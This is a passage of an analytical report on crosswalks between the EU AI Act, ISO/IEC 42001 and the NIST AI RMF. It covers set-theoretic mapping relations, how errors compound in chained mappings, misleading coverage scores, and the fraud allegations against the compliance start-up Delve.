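The argument about what each framework governs is the most convincing because it explains real gaps in both examples. The ISO controls apply to the chatbot but Article 10 does not, and a general data policy contains little information about one system's training data.

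Legal status is a weaker reason to reject equality. If a voluntary requirement and a legal one involved exactly the same work, a company that did it for one would have done it for both, although its certificate would still lack legal force. Legal status therefore mostly determines what counts as proof, which a crosswalk can record separately from the relation type. Article 4a is an exception because it changes what the company is allowed to do.

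The concept of risk matters much more in some rows than in others. The Act's lists determine whether Article 9 applies to a system, and if it does, the provider has to estimate actual risks. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard written for the Act, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An engineer working through NIST's Measure function could estimate the same quantities. It is therefore reasonable to map Article 9 to NIST's functions as an overlap, but matching the Act's high-risk category to a high score under NIST would be a false equivalence.

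EU law sometimes treats meeting one requirement as meeting another. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, a high-risk AI system that fulfils those rules counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties where certain product laws give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects, under what conditions and to what extent. These legal mappings run in one direction and have a defined scope, details that the label "equal" leaves out in an ordinary crosswalk.

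### Reusing the evidence

The usual reply is that companies can still save work if the requirements overlap enough for them to reuse the same evidence. Dhiman agrees, and proposes a single library of controls in eight areas, with each control linked to all three frameworks.

One of Dhiman's examples is software that sorts medical scans so that radiologists see urgent cases first. The provider carries out one risk exercise and links the result to Article 9, Map and Measure, and the ISO impact assessment. Clinical validation and tests of robustness and security also serve all three frameworks. The provider still records separately that the software is legally high-risk, regardless of the measurements. Dhiman has not tested the approach in a company and leaves measuring how much work it saves to future research.

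Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for the AI governance software company Credo AI, take the same idea further in *The Unified Control Framework*. They propose 42 controls that each serve several laws and risks. One control, setting up fairness testing, maps to New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. That law also requires a specific calculation of disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups, so the framework adds the calculation as a task that a company must complete before the control satisfies the law.

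This is a good way to handle overlap because it keeps the shared work in one place and the remainder visible, but someone has to list the remainder correctly. If a language model drafts the list and omits the calculation, the company's fairness tests will appear to satisfy the law. Eisenberg and colleagues validated their framework by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act. This shows that they could find a control for the Act's requirements, but not that an authority would accept the evidence. According to Dhiman, Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so the mapping needs redoing.

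NIST has also published crosswalks between the AI RMF and international standards. These can help a team find evidence to reuse, but, as NIST cautions about mappings in general, a crosswalk does not itself demonstrate compliance.

### Presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a system conforms to a suitable standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system, but it has to show where the system falls short. Without the presumption, the provider has to explain why the measures it chose are enough.

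To give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, a standard must be *harmonised*, meaning that a European standards organization adopted it at the Commission's request. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the presumption also depends on publication in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet these conditions, so certification under it gives no presumption.

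The standards are far behind schedule. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. In July 2026 they announced the first result, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of organizations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission then published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October.

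It was the only harmonised standard for the Act as of late October, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting of standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

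EN 18286 doesn't close the gaps in the two examples. An annex to the October 2025 draft lists the parts of the Act for which the standard would give a presumption of conformity: most of Article 17 (quality management), one sentence of Article 11 (technical documentation) and Article 72 (monitoring after sale). Articles 9 and 10 are missing because separate standards on risk management and data quality will cover them. The presumption would cover Article 17's requirement for a risk management system only if the provider's system complies with Article 9. A provider that fully follows the quality standard would therefore still have to prove its compliance with Articles 9 and 10 by other means.

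Under the draft, a provider may rely on other standards or on its own technical solutions. It must then document which essential requirements its harmonised standards do not fully cover, justify the measures it chose, and give objective evidence that it meets every requirement. Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 can be part of that evidence, but a crosswalk row alone can't, because it doesn't identify what remains uncovered.

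### How the European standard differs from ISO/IEC 42001

A tool that compares wording would find many matches between CEN-CENELEC's draft and ISO/IEC 42001, because the drafters reused some of the ISO text. According to their notes, the subclauses on leadership, policy and objectives are modified versions of the ISO ones, but the new objectives rest on different criteria because the purpose is regulatory.

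The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and a quality objective as a measurable goal that helps a provider meet them consistently. An organization using ISO/IEC 42001 has more freedom to choose its objectives. For example, it might aim to answer every customer complaint about its AI within two days. That target could suit its management system without helping it meet any of the legal duties that the European standard addresses.

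Similar titles are confusing even within the draft. Two subclauses deal with "actions to address risks", but subclause 6.1 covers risks to the quality management system, such as a lack of qualified staff to run it, while subclause 8.1 covers harm from the AI system. A note warns readers not to confuse them, but a program that matches titles wouldn't use the note.

| Title | Similarity by word count to ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1: "Actions to address risks and opportunities" |
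|---|---|
| Draft, 6.1: "Actions to address risks", with the addition "related to the functioning of the quality management system" | 0.53 |
| Draft, 8.1: "Actions to address risks" | 0.87 |

This measure, which again leaves out small words, matches the ISO clause with 8.1. The correspondence table in the draft instead pairs all of the draft's clause 6 with all of clause 6 in ISO/IEC 42001. Both pairings are partly right because the ISO clause covers risks to the management system as well as the assessment of AI risks. A mapper has to split the clause before choosing a relation.

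The official table doesn't specify the type of relation between matched requirements, and it leaves blanks beside the strategy for regulatory compliance and all of clause 9, on operation and control. The blanks are a useful first list of what a company with an ISO certificate may need to add, such as monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. But clause 9 also contains a subclause on documenting failures to meet requirements, which, according to a note, is identical to text in clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. If an evaluator used the table as a reference mapping, a model would lose a point for finding this match.

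The final standard may differ from the draft in such details, so a company should base its mapping on the published text.

### Language models and legal text

Bücheler and colleagues measured how well language models write two kinds of document that EU law requires. One was the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, for which the law prescribes no fixed format, and the other was part of a digital battery passport, which has a detailed technical template. Five models each wrote both documents 20 times with each of four prompts, for 800 outputs in total. Like mapping, this task requires a model to turn legal text into a structured list of duties.

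For the impact assessment, the prompt greatly affected how consistently the same items appeared across runs. A score of 1 means the same items appeared in every run.

| Model | Prompt with the text of the law | Prompt that expanded the law into 21 required items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.88 |
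| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Articles 9 and 10 of the EU AI Act resemble the GDPR text more than the battery template, because they describe outcomes without prescribing a format. A model would probably map them more consistently if a team first split each article into separate duties. Consistent mappings can still be wrong, and someone has to check the split itself.

The battery passports contained almost all the required fields, but only 13 of the 400 passed the full technical check, which also tests whether the parts fit together. The content score mainly measured whether the required information was present, so it can't show whether a lawyer would accept the document. The models were also far from today's best, and three of them were small.

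This experiment didn't test whether models can tell equivalent requirements from overlapping ones, and neither did the MIT AI Risk Initiative's test, in which models assigned the Act's risk levels to AI incidents. To build such a test, lawyers and auditors could label whether each duty in Articles 9 and 10 is equivalent to duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF or only overlaps with them. The two subclauses on "actions to address risks" would make a good minimal pair.

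People already use AI to draft mappings to the Act. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) maps the Act to a framework of AI adoption controls. Of the 31 items, Saxton marks 17 as met directly, 13 as met in part and one as out of scope. Saxton also states that AI helped with the first draft, gives the date of the human review and rates the confidence of each row. This follows much of NIST's advice on labelling such mappings, and the many partial matches suggest that Saxton didn't treat similar subjects as equivalent requirements.

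Even so, at least one row is out of date. It describes Article 4 as a duty to make sure staff are sufficiently AI literate. The Omnibus replaced that duty in July, more than three months before the draft. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The page links to the original 2024 version of the Act, which may explain the mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model or the reviewer introduced it.

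This error is fairly harmless, because a company that met the old duty would also meet the new one. The same mistake would be more serious with Article 5, which lists banned practices. A crosswalk based on the 2024 text would leave out the bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December.

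## Chaining mappings through a third framework

Compliance libraries derive new mappings from the ones they already contain, so an outdated row in a crosswalk to the AI Act can mislead people who have never opened that crosswalk, as well as those who use it.

Chaining reduces the number of mappings that experts have to make. Mapping every pair of 100 frameworks directly would take 4,950 mappings. If a library instead chooses one framework as a hub, experts only need to map the other 99 to it, and software can infer the remaining 4,851 mappings by looking up which requirements share a hub control. Adding another framework then takes one new mapping instead of 100. The drawback is that nobody has directly made 98% of the mappings in such a library.

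### A working hub and NIST's derived mappings

The Secure Controls Framework is a hub of this kind, covering more than 262 laws, regulations and frameworks. Mapping each pair of 262 documents directly would take 34,191 crosswalks. Version 2026.2 has 1,534 controls in 34 domains, according to STIG Viewer's *AI & Autonomous Technologies-Related Legal Requirements Definition*, a catalogue page for one of the controls.

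The publisher of the Secure Controls Framework relies on human experts to map requirements and also accepts proposals from outside. Contributors fill in a template with the text of each requirement, the matching control, one of NIST's five set relations and a strength from 1 to 10. They can also justify their choice, but this is optional. The publisher contrasts its expert-made tables with those that rival products make using language processing, but the drawback it gives is that US copyright does not protect machine-made content, which has no bearing on which tables are more accurate.

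NIST's public catalogue of mappings also infers relations through a shared document. A tool generates these mappings, which Keller and colleagues call derived relationship mappings, when a user asks for a comparison. In their example, a company wants to relate SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information, to the Cybersecurity Framework. Requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171 maps to CM-8, a control in SP 800-53 on keeping an inventory of system components. Four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework also map to CM-8, so the company can start with those four instead of reading all 106.

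Two of the four, ID.AM-01 and ID.AM-02, are about inventories, as is part of requirement 3.4.1. The other two are about maintaining hardware and monitoring systems for signs of attack. An inventory helps with both but isn't enough for either. The chain has narrowed the search to four candidates, which a person still has to read.

NIST does not treat these results as authoritative. Keller and colleagues describe them as unverified and as an aid to an organization's own analysis. They warn that even when the relation is "equal", the two requirements may not be identical, and implementing one does not imply compliance with the other. This is stricter than pure logic, in which two equal links always imply a third. The caution is justified partly because NIST's "equal" allows small differences, which can add up to a significant one across two links.

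### What two relations imply about a third

Set theory determines what a chain of mappings can establish. *Algebras of ontology alignment relations* (Euzenat, 2008) proposes treating the relations in ontology matching as an algebra, in which two relations combine to give a third. The table applies this idea to NIST's five relations. Each row gives the relation of requirement A to hub control B, each column gives the relation of B to requirement C, and each cell lists every relation that A can then have to C.

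| A to B | B equal to C | B subset of C | B superset of C | B overlaps C | B unrelated to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | equal | subset | superset | overlap | none |
| **Subset** | subset | subset | any of the five | subset, overlap or none | none |
| **Superset** | superset | any except none | superset | superset or overlap | superset, overlap or none |
| **Overlap** | overlap | subset or overlap | superset, overlap or none | any of the five | superset, overlap or none |
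| **None** | none | subset, overlap or none | none | subset, overlap or none | any of the five |

If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. If A is a superset of B and B overlaps C, then A either overlaps C or is a superset of it. A contains everything in B, including what B shares with C and what C lacks, so A can't be equal to C or a subset of it.

If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, it doesn't follow that A overlaps C, because A and C may share different parts of B. Two "none" links don't show whether A and C are related either. Keller and colleagues note, in discussing gap analysis, that requirements in two documents may both lack a counterpart in the Cybersecurity Framework and still be related. For example, the Secure Controls Framework has no control for the AI Act's limits on live facial recognition by police, so no chain through it can connect those limits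 to similar ones in another law.

For reusing audit evidence, the table reduces to one rule: meeting A guarantees meeting C only if both links, read from A to C, are "equal" or "superset".

#### Conditions on the table

Inants and Euzenat (2015) point out in *An algebra of qualitative taxonomical relations for ontology alignments* that this kind of inference is sound only if none of the classes is empty. If B were a heading with no duties under it, A and C could both contain B without having anything in common.

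Both links also have to use the same rationale and the same reading of B. In NIST's pair of TLS controls, which control is the "superset" depends on whether the mapper compares what the controls permit or what they require. Chaining a link based on one comparison to a link based on the other can reverse the conclusion.

NIST's supportive relations need even more care. Scarfone and colleagues warn users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. For example, a training course may support a company's incident response by teaching staff whom to call, and the response process may support the company's legal duty to notify the authorities, but the course could still contribute nothing to the notification.

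Software also cannot calculate the strength of a chained mapping by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose requirement A has two duties, both of which are among the ten duties of hub control B, and requirement C covers eight of those ten. Multiplying 100% by 80% gives 80% coverage of A, but C covers none of A if A's two duties are the two that C leaves out. Inants, Atencia and Euzenat have worked out how to compose weighted relations when each weight is a measured proportion of shared members. The strengths in the Secure Controls Framework are experts' ratings, so that method does not apply to them.

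#### Why a broad hub gives weak chains

A hub framework is meant to cover everything in the frameworks it maps. Its controls are therefore often broader than the requirements that map to them, which makes "subset of" a common label. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) has 28 rows that link parts of Article 9, on risk management, to a control. Of these, 20 are overlaps, 8 are subsets, and none is "equal" or "superset".

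This is a bad starting point for inference. If the second framework's requirement is also a subset of the same control, the second link is read in reverse, so the chain runs from subset to superset and all five relations remain possible. Whenever each requirement is either a "subset of" the hub control or "intersects with" it, the two requirements may have no relationship. For Article 9, a chain through this hub can guarantee common content only if the other framework's requirement equals the hub control or contains it.

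### Two identical chains, one good and one bad

One hub control, AAT-07, calls for decision makers from diverse backgrounds to map, measure and manage AI risks. Three requirements from the frameworks in the previous section overlap with it. The relations come from the AI Act table and two Secure Controls Framework documents, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) and *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026).

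| Requirement | What it calls for | Relation to AAT-07 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(2)(a) | Identify and analyse foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Overlap | 8 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.2 | Assess AI risks | Overlap | 5 |
| NIST AI RMF, GOVERN 3.1 | Have a diverse team inform decisions about AI risks | Overlap | 5 |

The chain from Article 9(2)(a) to the ISO clause connects two requirements that belong together, since both call for a risk analysis. The chain from Article 9(2)(a) to GOVERN 3.1 connects two that don't. Article 9(2)(a) overlaps with AAT-07 on the risk work, while GOVERN 3.1 overlaps with it mainly on the diverse team. A provider could appoint a committee with a wide range of backgrounds and never analyse the risks of its credit-scoring software, and a single engineer could carry out the whole analysis.

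Both chains have the same labels, the same rationale (functional) and the same strengths (8 and 5), so software that reads only those fields can't distinguish the good pair from the bad one.

A language model that reads the texts would probably reject the bad pair, but other chains produce bad pairs that look more plausible. Article 9(5)(c) and GOVERN 2.2 both overlap with the hub's control on role-based training. Article 9(5)(c) requires providers to give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, who are usually their customers. GOVERN 2.2 calls for training the organization's own personnel and partners. A summary of either requirement could read "provides AI training", but a company that trains only its staff follows much of GOVERN 2.2 and may have done nothing for its customers.

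### How errors accumulate

So far the links themselves have been correct. Suppose instead that each link has a 90% chance of being right. If errors are independent, both links in a two-link chain are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and all three links in a three-link chain are right 73% of the time. For 95% of two-link chains to have no errors, each link would have to be right about 97.5% of the time.

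The 81% is the share of chains in which both links are correct, which differs from the share that reach a correct conclusion. If one requirement overlaps with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third don't necessarily overlap. Two wrong links also occasionally connect requirements that do match.

When the same model makes both links, its errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misinterprets a hub control, it may repeat the error each time it maps a framework to that control. If it tends to match requirements because their wording is similar, it will do that in both links. It may also have learned the same mistake about both frameworks from published crosswalks.

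When the two links' errors tend to occur in the same chains, more chains are sound. If each link is wrong 10% of the time, the share of chains with both links right equals 80% plus the share with both wrong.

| Errors in the two links | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0% | 80% |
| Independent | 1% | 81% |
| Always coincide | 10% | 90% |

However, shared errors are harder to find. They cluster around particular hub controls, so most mappings on one subject may be wrong while the rest of the library is fine. If a model confuses training for customers with training for staff, it can make the same mistake in both links and again when asked to compare the two requirements directly, so the direct comparison may not reveal the error.

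A wrong row at the hub also affects more mappings than one in a direct crosswalk. The Secure Controls Framework's March 2026 table labels Article 4 of the AI Act "equal" to a control under which an organization defines, assesses and documents the proficiency its AI operators need. The table quotes the article's original wording, which required measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. A company could define a standard, test its staff, record that half of them failed and do nothing more. That would satisfy the control but not the article, so "overlap" would be a safer label.

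Clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the same control. If the first link is "equal", the composition table guarantees that Article 4 and clause 5.1 overlap, but if it is "overlap", they may not. Changing the first link from "equal" to "overlap" also affects the chains from Article 4 to every other framework with a row for that control, which could be dozens in a library of 100 frameworks.

The hub is easier to keep up to date, because correcting one row corrects all the chains that use it. After the Digital Omnibus replaced the duty in Article 4, for instance, an editor could update the hub's entry once, rather than finding and revising the article's entry in every direct crosswalk.

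### Identity links on the web

The most extensive experience with chained equivalences comes from web data. Libraries, encyclopedias and government agencies publish data in which every person, place or thing has its own web identifier. Publishers often create different identifiers for the same thing and connect them with a link called owl:sameAs, from the ontology language OWL. The link means strict identity, so everything true of one is true of the other. It is also transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, software may conclude that A is the same as C.

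In practice, publishers used it for much weaker relations. In *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same*, Halpin, Hayes and colleagues (2010) asked people to judge a random sample of 250 links. The judges often disagreed, and later researchers cite the study for an error rate of about one in five. Some links joined things that were only very similar, or that were the same in one context but not in another. For example, a city and its metropolitan area may be interchangeable on a tourist map but not in a table of populations.

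In *sameAs.cc*, Beek, Raad and colleagues (2018) collected more than 558 million distinct owl:sameAs statements and grouped all identifiers connected by chains of these links. This produced about 49 million groups. Taken literally, the links implied that all 177,794 identifiers in the largest group referred to the same thing, although they included names for Albert Einstein, names for countries, and an empty text string.

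A few errors can produce such a group. Suppose one set of 1,000 identifiers correctly refers to Einstein and another set of 1,000 correctly refers to Germany. One false link between the two sets makes every Einstein identifier equal to every Germany identifier, which creates a million (1,000 × 1,000) false pairs. Another false link can then join a third set to all 2,000 identifiers. The group of 177,794 identifiers implies almost 16 billion pairs, but as few as 177,793 links could connect them.

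Mapping through a compliance hub is safer in one respect, because the chains usually stop after two links. Chains become longer and riskier when a library connects several hubs, or when software treats "equal" as transitive across all its crosswalks.

#### Finding the false links

Researchers developed several ways to find bad links without checking hundreds of millions by hand.

- De Melo (2013), in *Not Quite the Same*, used the fact that a well-kept dataset rarely has two identifiers for one thing. If a chain merges two identifiers from the same dataset, at least one link in the chain is probably wrong, and an algorithm looks for a small set of links whose removal separates them.
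- Paulheim (2014), in *Identifying Wrong Links between Datasets by Multi-dimensional Outlier Detection*, looked for links that connect unusual combinations of types or properties, on the assumption that most links are right.
- Raad, Beek and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics*, used only the pattern of links. Identifiers for the same thing tend to form dense clusters. A link is suspicious if it is one of very few between two clusters, and more so if only one of the two publishers asserts it.

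De Melo's idea suits crosswalks well because a control catalogue seldom contains the same control twice. If a chain of "equal" rows links two different controls in the same catalogue, the chain may contain an error, and someone should inspect every row in it. The network method is harder to apply to a hub, because each framework normally links only to the centre and there are no dense clusters to compare.

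### Using a chain to check a direct mapping

Chains are more useful for checking a direct mapping than for replacing it. One check uses the composition table. It resembles the logical repair used in ontology matching but needs no axioms. For example, Article 9(1) of the AI Act is a subset of the hub's control on risk management programmes. If another requirement only overlaps with that control, the two requirements can't be equal. A direct crosswalk that labels them "equal" therefore contains an error, unless one of the hub's rows is wrong. This check can detect some false equivalences without a reference mapping, but it can't test the most common kind of chain. In that kind, both requirements only overlap with the hub's control, so any relation between them is still possible.

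A looser check compares the pairs themselves. Voicu compared a model's mapping with one routed through the CIS Controls, and the two agreed on 7 of 11 controls. Suppose a direct mapping gives yes-or-no answers on 1,000 pairs and is right on 90%, while a chain with independent errors is right on 81%.

| | Chain right | Chain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping right | 729 pairs, agree | 171 pairs, disagree |
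| Direct mapping wrong | 81 pairs, disagree | 19 pairs, agree |

Although the chain is less accurate than the direct mapping, a reviewer who reads the 252 pairs on which they disagree will find 81 of the direct mapping's 100 errors. Only 19 of the 748 pairs on which they agree are wrong, an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 10% for the direct mapping as a whole.

The benefit of chaining depends on the chain being independent of the direct mapping, so the links to the third framework should not come from the model that made that mapping. Chains made by human experts are a better check, but the Secure Controls Framework publishes its tables online, so a model may have learned from the same rows used to test it.

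A chain can also suggest pairs that a direct mapping left out. Even a chain of two overlaps is worth following up for this purpose, as long as the software presents the result as a candidate and does not carry audit evidence across.

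## Coverage scores and the Delve allegations

Compliance software often condenses a crosswalk into one percentage, such as "80% covered", which managers can use to plan work and budgets. This coverage score is the share of one framework's requirements that an organization appears to meet because of mappings from another:

Coverage of B = requirements in B with a mapping from something the organization already does ÷ all requirements in B

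### How wrong rows shorten the work list

Suppose a company meets every requirement in framework A and wants to adopt framework B, which has 100 requirements. The crosswalk links 80 of them to a requirement in A, with one row for each. The software shows 80% coverage and puts the other 20 requirements on a work list.

If the crosswalk's precision is 0.85, 68 of the 80 rows are right and 12 are false equivalences. Unless the company happens to meet those 12 requirements for some other reason, it has 32 gaps, but only 20 are on the list. The software has marked the other 12 as done, so nobody is looking for them.

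The score can be exactly right even when the work list is wrong. Suppose the crosswalk also fails to link 12 requirements that the company does meet through A. The company then meets 80 requirements, which matches the score, but the work list contains 12 unnecessary tasks and only 8 of the company's 20 real gaps.

Partial matches make the problem worse. A precision of 0.85 may mean only that 68 rows name a related pair, as in this example:

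| Correct relation of A to B | Requirements in B | Software's status | Does meeting A meet B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal or superset | 30 | Covered | Yes |
| Subset or overlap | 38 | Covered | Only in part |
| No useful relation | 12 | Covered | No |
| No row in the crosswalk | 20 | Gap | No |

The software still shows 80%, but the company fully meets only 30 of the 100 requirements. Giving half credit for each of the 38 partial matches would lower the score to 49%, which isn't much more useful because it doesn't identify the remaining work. For example, a company that encrypts its backups but keeps no copy at a second site still needs to add one. It would be better to show full and partial matches separately and keep the unfinished part of each partial match on the work list.

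Coverage is also a poor way to compare mapping tools. Adding a row, correct or not, can raise the score but never lower it. Lowering the similarity threshold therefore tends to raise the score, and a tool that links everything to everything will reach 100%.

### Two scores for the same pair of frameworks

Coverage depends on the direction of the mapping because each direction has its own denominator. One compliance vendor displays coverage between ISO 27001 and a security list from OWASP, a software security non-profit, as 9% in one direction and 62% in the other. These scores don't measure whether the vendor's mappings are correct.

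A difference that large can occur even when the mapping is correct. Suppose framework A has 100 requirements, framework B has 10, and 9 requirements in A correspond to 6 in B. A company that meets all of A then covers 60% of B, while a company that meets all of B covers 9% of A. A sales page that advertises "60% overlap" without giving the direction could lead the second company to expect far less work than it has.

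### When the starting evidence is false

All these examples assume that the company meets the requirements in framework A. If 10% of its statuses for that framework are wrong, and these errors are independent of the mapping errors, only about 61 of the 80 requirements marked as covered are marked correctly (80 × 0.85 × 0.9), even if every correct row is a full match. Even a perfect crosswalk would copy a false status from one framework to the next.

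The dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, concerns this kind of evidence. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the company had quickly reached a $300 million valuation and joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In March 2026, an anonymous author who works for a former customer accused it of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company skipped major requirements while telling clients they had achieved 100% compliance, and wrote conclusions that only an independent auditor may write.

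Software that divides by the wrong total can show a misleading 100% even when every row is correct. For example, if a platform's checklist contains only 80 of a framework's 100 requirements, a customer who completes every task sees 100%. This is a possible explanation, but it has not been established that Delve's platform worked this way.

### The allegations about the reports

Most of the allegations concern SOC 2, a type of report on how a company protects data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. The company describes its systems and lists its controls, and an independent accounting firm must choose the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. In a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of time.

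In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email about a leaked spreadsheet with links to audit reports. DeepDelver and other customers later analysed 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. The allegations about these files fall into two main groups.

One allegation is that the auditor's conclusions were written before the client had provided basic information. DeepDelver describes drafts that already contained test procedures, test results and the auditor's final verdict when the client had not yet supplied a signature, a company description or a diagram.

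The other allegation is that the reports came from one template. The same sentence about endpoint security appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights, an online trade publication, overstates this finding when it says the investigation found 493 of 494 reports "nearly identical". DeepDelver does claim that nearly all the text came from a template, but the figure of 493 counts the reports that contain the endpoint security sentence.

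Shared descriptions of controls are weak evidence of fraud, because companies that buy the same software may adopt the same controls. The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that four controls could not be tested, for the same reasons:

| Control | Reason given in all 259 reports |
|---|---|
| Respond to security incidents | No incidents reported |
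| Communicate significant changes in key roles | No significant changes |
| Delete a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customers left |
| Maintain cybersecurity insurance | No cyber incidents reported |

Any one company might have had no changes in key roles during a three-month period. But even if each company independently had a 95% chance of no changes, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than 1 in 500,000. The insurance row is clearly wrong, because an auditor can ask for the policy whether or not there has been an incident.

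These figures are strong evidence of copying in the leaked files but weaker evidence about the final reports, because many of the files were drafts. An auditor who received a prefilled draft could still have done real tests and corrected it. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms simply signed the same template. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' test records would settle much of this.

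### Delve's denial and later changes

Delve rejects the central allegations. In its first public reply, *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March, the company denies issuing compliance reports. It says its software collects evidence and gives auditors access to it, customers edit a draft report, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report.

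The company attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that auditors provide. It says its prefilled board minutes, policies and forms are starting points that customers must review and modify, not evidence.

This reply explains the shared control descriptions quite well. It doesn't explain why a draft would contain test results when Delve itself says the independent tests come after the draft. It also doesn't address the four identical results in the Type II reports.

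In a later, more conciliatory statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologized to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free repeat audits to all active customers, and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The last measure implies that some automation interacted with audits, but not that it wrote their conclusions.

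Kaushik also says that the posts mix fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal internal data. If so, the attacker may have broken the law, and readers have reason to ask how the author selected the material. But the statement also identifies the spreadsheet as Delve's own, and how someone obtained a document doesn't determine whether its contents are true.

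### Findings since March

No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on the allegations by early December 2026. The Tech reported in April that Y Combinator had dropped Delve, but that was a business decision and doesn't establish what happened in the audits.

Delve is a defendant in at least one lawsuit, which ComplianceHub, a compliance news site, describes as a class action in a Texas federal court over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. In March, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and Mercor was among the companies affected. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. The amended complaint of 5 April alleges that such certifications were fabricated and cites at least 494 fabricated reports, which matches the total number of SOC 2 files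 in the leak.

These claims were unproven when ComplianceHub wrote about them that month, and no defendant had been found liable. Mercor was not a Delve customer and was connected to the company through LiteLLM. To show that the certifications contributed to the harm, the plaintiffs would have to show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certifications and that a genuine audit would have exposed a weakness the attackers used. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve and seek a new certification elsewhere as an implicit admission that the old one was inadequate. That inference is weak, because a company with excellent security would also have good reason to replace a certificate its customers no longer trusted.

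The case concerns allegations of fabricated evidence and audits that were not independent. It contains no measurement of how often a mapping was wrong, so even a win for the plaintiffs would not document harm from a wrong crosswalk. The allegations also provide little evidence about language models. DeepDelver says the product contained almost no AI and consisted mainly of templates and forms, although Delve disputes this.

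### Customers, auditors and buyers

The case is more informative about how people use compliance documents. DeepDelver gives an unusually frank account of being a Delve customer. DeepDelver's company adopted Delve's standard policies although staff knew they described security measures the company did not have. Staff felt they could not spare the week of work needed to correct them. They also worried that the prefilled material would never pass an audit, but Delve reportedly assured them that no client had ever failed one and that no auditor had flagged a problem. This should have worried them more, since some failures would be expected among hundreds of companies.

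The false statements then spread to a buyer's security questionnaire. Delve's software used the policies to answer about 70% of the questions, and its answers repeated claims about backup tests and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by specialists) that the company had not done. In these cases the software matched each question to the right policy, but the policy was false. The company kept quiet about the answers, and the trouble began when a buyer asked to see the penetration test report.

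Public web pages could mislead buyers in the same way. The author's company could publish a page listing its security measures as soon as it logged in to Delve, before doing any work, and the list was the same after the audit. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* relays the same author's claim that 321 of 322 such pages listed identical controls.

Some buyers asked hard questions, but according to DeepDelver, quite a few large buyers never opened the report and only ticked an internal box. Each party could therefore assume that another had done the checking. The customer expected the auditor to catch inaccurate policies, buyers relied on the auditor's signature, and, if the allegations are true, the auditor relied on the draft.

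A company can be secure even if its compliance report is questionable. Scape, a Delve customer, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve, and that the question is whether anyone verified them properly. Buyers can't answer that question from the report alone.

ComplianceHub sensibly advises buyers to request the full report instead of trusting a badge, confirm the auditor's accreditation, and ask which controls the auditor tested and over what period. A careful reader of the full report might have noticed the mismatch in the insurance row, but a buyer with only one report can't tell that hundreds of other companies received the same results.

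### Who answers for the work

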